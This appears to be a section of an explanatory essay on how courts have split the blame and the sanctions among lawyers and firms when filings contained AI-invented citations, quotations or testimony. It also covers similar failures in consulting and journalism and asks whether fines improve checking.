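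The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants and scoring people's credit, so most office drafting falls outside it. Awareness of automation bias is probably a weak safeguard, because general warnings achieved little in experiments. The Act originally applied its duties for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products, so employers should check the amended timetable.

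### What the best-known count includes

The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up, mostly false citations. Vaquill reports that on 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. It had listed 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By the end of May 2026 it had 1,522. Charlotin therefore added about five cases a day in both periods. He had described roughly the same pace in December, up from two or three a day in September 2025.

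Charlotin includes cases where a court found or implied that somebody had relied on made-up material, including some where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer. Of these, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Some of those sums are the other side's legal fees rather than fines.

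People who represented themselves account for 885 of the American entries, or 59%. They have no licence to lose and usually no colleague to ask. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that most Americans can't afford a lawyer. She analysed 114 cases up to October 2025 in which lawyers had filed the errors. Of the 129 firms and offices, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. She links this to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. That seems plausible, but most American law firms are small anyway, so the figures don't show how much worse small firms are at checking.

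Vaquill found that in about 80% of the American entries involving lawyers, the AI tool was unidentified or the court had only implied that AI was used. Where the record names a tool, ChatGPT is the most common, but products made for lawyers also appear. In a 2026 federal appeal, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an assistant from the owner of the legal database Westlaw. A firm's ban on ChatGPT alone would not have prevented this.

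These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many errors courts missed. Vaquill counted 361 American entries involving lawyers in the database for 2026 up to October, a total consistent with very different error rates. If lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in that time and courts caught a tenth of the bad ones, about 3.6% of the documents contained made-up material. If lawyers filed five million and courts caught half of the bad ones, the share was about 0.014%.

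The rise from 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024 to 207 in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Lawyers may have become more careless, more of them may have used AI, or their opponents may have learned to look for its errors. Even the number of known cases depends on who counts them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database in early June, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively.

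### How courts have divided the blame

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer did the research and another signed the brief. The judge imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they kept defending the decisions after the other side said it couldn't find them.

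An AI's mistake can evidently spread even through the document that corrects it. The judge attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis then copied the decision's text into their databases, with links to other invented decisions, and removed it a few days later.

In the Kansas patent case, five lawyers signed two briefs for the same client, and the court found that all five had broken Rule 11. It set the consequences by each lawyer's share of the fault. The main brief contained eleven false or misleading uses of legal authority. One of the lawyers, who worked alone with a paralegal, had asked ChatGPT for court decisions that supported the client, and had later told it to play the judge and write an order in the client's favour. His mother and aunt were dying at the time. He told none of the other lawyers that he had used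 AI, and he asked the court to punish only him.

| Lawyer | Part in the main brief | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel | Drafted it with ChatGPT and didn't check the citations | $5,000 fine, removal from the case, a report to disciplinary authorities, new checking procedures |
| Lead lawyer, who ran the main firm | Didn't read it | $3,000 fine, new checking procedures for the firm |
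| Senior lawyer at the main firm | Didn't read it | $3,000 fine |
| Local lawyer who filed it | Read it on the day it was due but didn't check the citations | A fine |
| Junior lawyer at the main firm | Made small edits | No further sanction |

Each of the other four relied on somebody else to check. If all five had read the brief, each with a 50% chance of spotting an error, at least one would have spotted it 97% of the time. The local lawyer did read it, but none of the citations caught his attention. He had noticed and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, but a made-up citation can look complete.

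The court found that the junior lawyer's superiors had put him in "an untenable position". They hadn't asked him to review the substance of the brief, and its author had thirty years' experience. But he still broke the rule by signing it without a reasonable inquiry. He was close to being in a moral crumple zone, and the court recognised this by setting the fines according to each lawyer's control and seniority.

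The main firm argued that it banned AI and had no reason to suspect an outsider of using it. The court replied that a ban without training, enforcement or a way of checking would not prevent another failure, especially when the firm worked with lawyers the ban didn't cover. The court was also unimpressed by the co-counsel's promise never to use AI for case law again. The promise didn't address what the court saw as his failure, which was using a tool he didn't understand and not checking what it produced.

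Another court was more lenient towards a local lawyer. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a brief with AI-generated citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The local lawyer in Kansas had also received the brief late, on the day it was due, and had apologised, yet the court fined him. Both judges found that the local lawyer had broken a rule, but they evidently disagreed about how much blame a lawyer bears for signing a brief he received late.

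### When the firm had a good policy

In another Delaware case, the lawyer who signed a brief with made-up quotations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes how the lawyer drafted and condensed arguments with an AI search tool the firm was still trying out. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the authorities himself. The decisions he cited were real, but some of the quotations and legal claims attributed to them were not. When the other side pointed this out, he filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions.

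In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) ordered the lawyer and the firm to explain themselves. The judge wrote that a signature on a filing is a certification to the court, not a formality, and that a lawyer can't meet that duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". Under the Delaware court's version of Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances.

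The judge later found such circumstances. Brinsa reports that the firm's policy already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and that more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The lawyer had to pay $2,500, and the firm paid nothing. The judge also saw no point in sending him to a course on AI ethics, because the lawyer had already taken several and helped run the firm's own training.

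The outcome for the lawyer seems fair. He controlled the brief, knew the risks better than almost anyone at the firm, and could have opened the decisions he cited. The outcome for the firm is harder to judge. If courts excuse firms that have a good policy and a training record, firms will have a useful incentive to adopt both, but less reason to check whether anyone follows the policy. In this case, the person who knew the policy best didn't follow it. A firm that doesn't show the court its policy gets less credit. ComplexDiscovery describes a firm that told a court it banned staff from drafting legal documents with AI, but never supplied the policy or explained how lawyers learned of it. The court struck out the firm's whole brief and referred the matter to the disciplinary authorities.

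### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

Clients can have far more at stake than their lawyers. A lawyer appealing a man's murder conviction gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case papers, expecting "a bulletproof summary" (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. In September 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him for possible discipline. The court said he had shown little remorse and little concern for his client. He told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake.

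The client is serving a life sentence and lost time on his appeal, which was still pending when the court fined his former lawyer. A public defender has taken over the appeal.

This sort of error is also harder to catch than an invented court decision. Anyone can search for a decision's name in a minute, but to check a summary of a trial, the lawyer has to do the reading he had hoped to avoid. He has to read the relevant parts of the transcript, and he may have to read all of it to find what the summary left out.

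### What happens after the error comes to light

Judges often base penalties partly on how lawyers respond when someone finds an error. Vaquill gives two examples from federal appeals courts in 2026. In one, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more open. In the other, the court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, but said a lesser penalty might have been enough if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they tried to correct the brief. Encouraging honesty saves the work of an investigation, but it also makes the size of a fine a poor measure of how careless the checking was.

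Similar conduct can also have very different costs. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a lawyer deleted invented decisions from a brief, and the court treated this as a cover-up because the legal claims they had supported stayed in. The Delaware lawyer who removed only the quotation marks did something similar. He paid $2,500, while the Oregon total reached $110,204, the largest sum Vaquill counted for an American case involving a lawyer. That total could include the other side's fees, and the cases differed in other ways, but a lawyer could hardly have predicted the gap.

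Fines also don't compensate the people who did the checking. In Kansas, the opposing lawyers found the false citations and listed them for the court, but Rule 11 didn't allow the judge to award them legal fees because she had started the sanctions proceedings herself. In other cases, the opponent gets paid. Bloomberg Government reports that a law firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their invented citations. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a lawyer whom a federal judge barred from a case in Massachusetts and ordered to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

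Clients sometimes pay directly. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes Ader, in which the court made the defendants and their lawyers compensate the other side for the delay caused by false quotations. More often, clients lose part of their argument. The Kansas court refused to let the lawyers replace the false authorities with real ones, which left the client's brief with only three of the decisions it had cited.

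A firm may also assign blame differently from the court. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania recounts that one lawyer admitted her own wrongful reliance and fired her firm's junior lawyer. The junior lawyer may have deserved to be fired, but a supervisor also has a duty to check the work. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the court held that supervising lawyers should at least read and understand every pleading and check its citations. If they do, a junior's mistake will usually reach the court only if the supervisor misses it too.

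### Failures outside the courts

When consultants make such errors, the client may recover part of the fee. In 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte on the computer system that the government uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist, and it also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work. It agreed to repay the final instalment of its roughly A$440,000 contract. The government department said the report's recommendations still stood.

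Deloitte bore part of the cost, and no individual consultant had to answer publicly for the errors. Almost the reverse happened in Delaware, where the lawyer paid and the law firm did not. A refund gives a firm a reason to improve its reviews, and the firm can assign the people and hours to do so. But the client still paid most of the fee for a report whose references it could no longer trust, and had accepted the report without noticing the problem. If the academic hadn't looked up the references, Deloitte would have received the full fee.

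The technology magazine *Ars Technica* withdrew an article in February 2026 because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a real software developer. The reporter publicly took the blame, explaining that he had been ill and had used AI tools while collecting quotations from the developer's writing. The magazine's editor apologised and noted that its rules already forbade publishing unlabelled AI-generated material. As with the main firm in the Kansas case, a ban did not help much when nobody compared the finished text with its source. The magazine and the reporter both lost some of their readers' trust, and the developer, who had done nothing wrong, had to correct the false quotations.

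These two cases are not a fair sample of failures in consulting or journalism. In court, opposing lawyers are paid to look for mistakes, and judges record them. A consulting report may have no reader with a reason to look up its references, so a lack of known failures in a field may only mean that nobody checks.

### Do personal sanctions improve checking?

Critics of personal sanctions can point to people who didn't learn from them. Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations* reports that a court fined a lawyer $5,000 and ordered him to take classes on AI ethics, after it had fined him $2,500 for the same offense. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who each appeared in more than one case. Some of those cases may have overlapped, so the lawyers may not have had a chance to learn from the first.

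The usual fines may also be too small to make thorough checking financially worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and a brief cites 20 decisions. Confirming that the decisions exist takes a minute each and costs $100 in total. Reading them to see whether they support the argument takes fifteen minutes each and costs $1,500. If there is a 10% chance that the brief cites an invented decision, and the court would notice half the time and impose the median penalty of $3,000, the lawyer's expected loss is $150, which is enough to justify confirming that the decisions exist. If the chance of a misdescribed decision is also 10%, and courts notice those just as often, the expected loss is again $150, far less than the $1,500 cost of reading every decision.

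These numbers are hypothetical, and they leave out the damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may matter more than the fine. But they illustrate how modest fines could reduce invented decisions but not false descriptions of real ones, the kind of error in the second Delaware case. Larger fines would change the calculation. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" one to get lawyers' attention.

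A larger fine doesn't give an overworked lawyer more time, and clients may be making that problem worse. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports a survey of 657 in-house lawyers. Of these, 59% said they had seen no savings from their outside firms' use of AI, and 61% planned to press for changes in how those firms price and deliver their work. A firm that charges less because AI wrote the draft still has to pay somebody to read the decisions. If nobody budgets for that, the person who signs will have to either read them unpaid or risk signing without reading them. The pension-fund analyst faced a similar choice when she checked figures in her own time.

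The best reply to the critics is that a signature is useful only if the signer is held responsible for it. Judges can't look up every citation in every brief. Bloomberg Government quotes a judge in one of the busiest court divisions in the United States who said there were "scant resources to spare" for finding AI's errors. Judges therefore rely on the signature as a sign that someone has already checked. If there were no penalty for a false signature, careless lawyers would sign as readily as careful ones, and judges would have to check every brief themselves or trust none of them. An investment committee relies on a manager's name on a report in the same way.

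This reply shows why somebody must be held responsible, but not why it should be the signer alone. A judge learns something from the signature only if the signer has checked the filing, and the signer's employer often decides whether there is time to check. That is a good argument for the default in Delaware's rule, under which the firm shares responsibility, and for the Kansas court's approach. The court fined individuals and also ordered the people who ran the two firms to describe, in a public filing, how they would check citations in future. The critics' objection is much stronger against a fine alone than against an order like that.

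Nobody has shown that either kind of order reduces errors. Fines and recorded cases have both risen, but AI use has almost certainly risen too, and there might have been even more errors without the fines. A court could test this by requiring new checking procedures from a random half of the firms it sanctions, and later having someone check a sample of citations from both groups. This would also reveal errors that opposing lawyers had missed.

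In the meantime, courts could ask lawyers who sign a brief to mark which of the cited decisions they have read and to name who read each of the others. In the Kansas case, such a list would have shown before the brief was filed that nobody had read the decisions ChatGPT supplied, unless somebody lied. Lawyers might tick the boxes without reading the decisions, as tired users approve an AI agent's requests without reading them. But a false tick beside a particular decision is harder to excuse as an oversight than a signature at the end of a long brief, and a junior lawyer could leave a box empty without accusing a senior colleague of anything.
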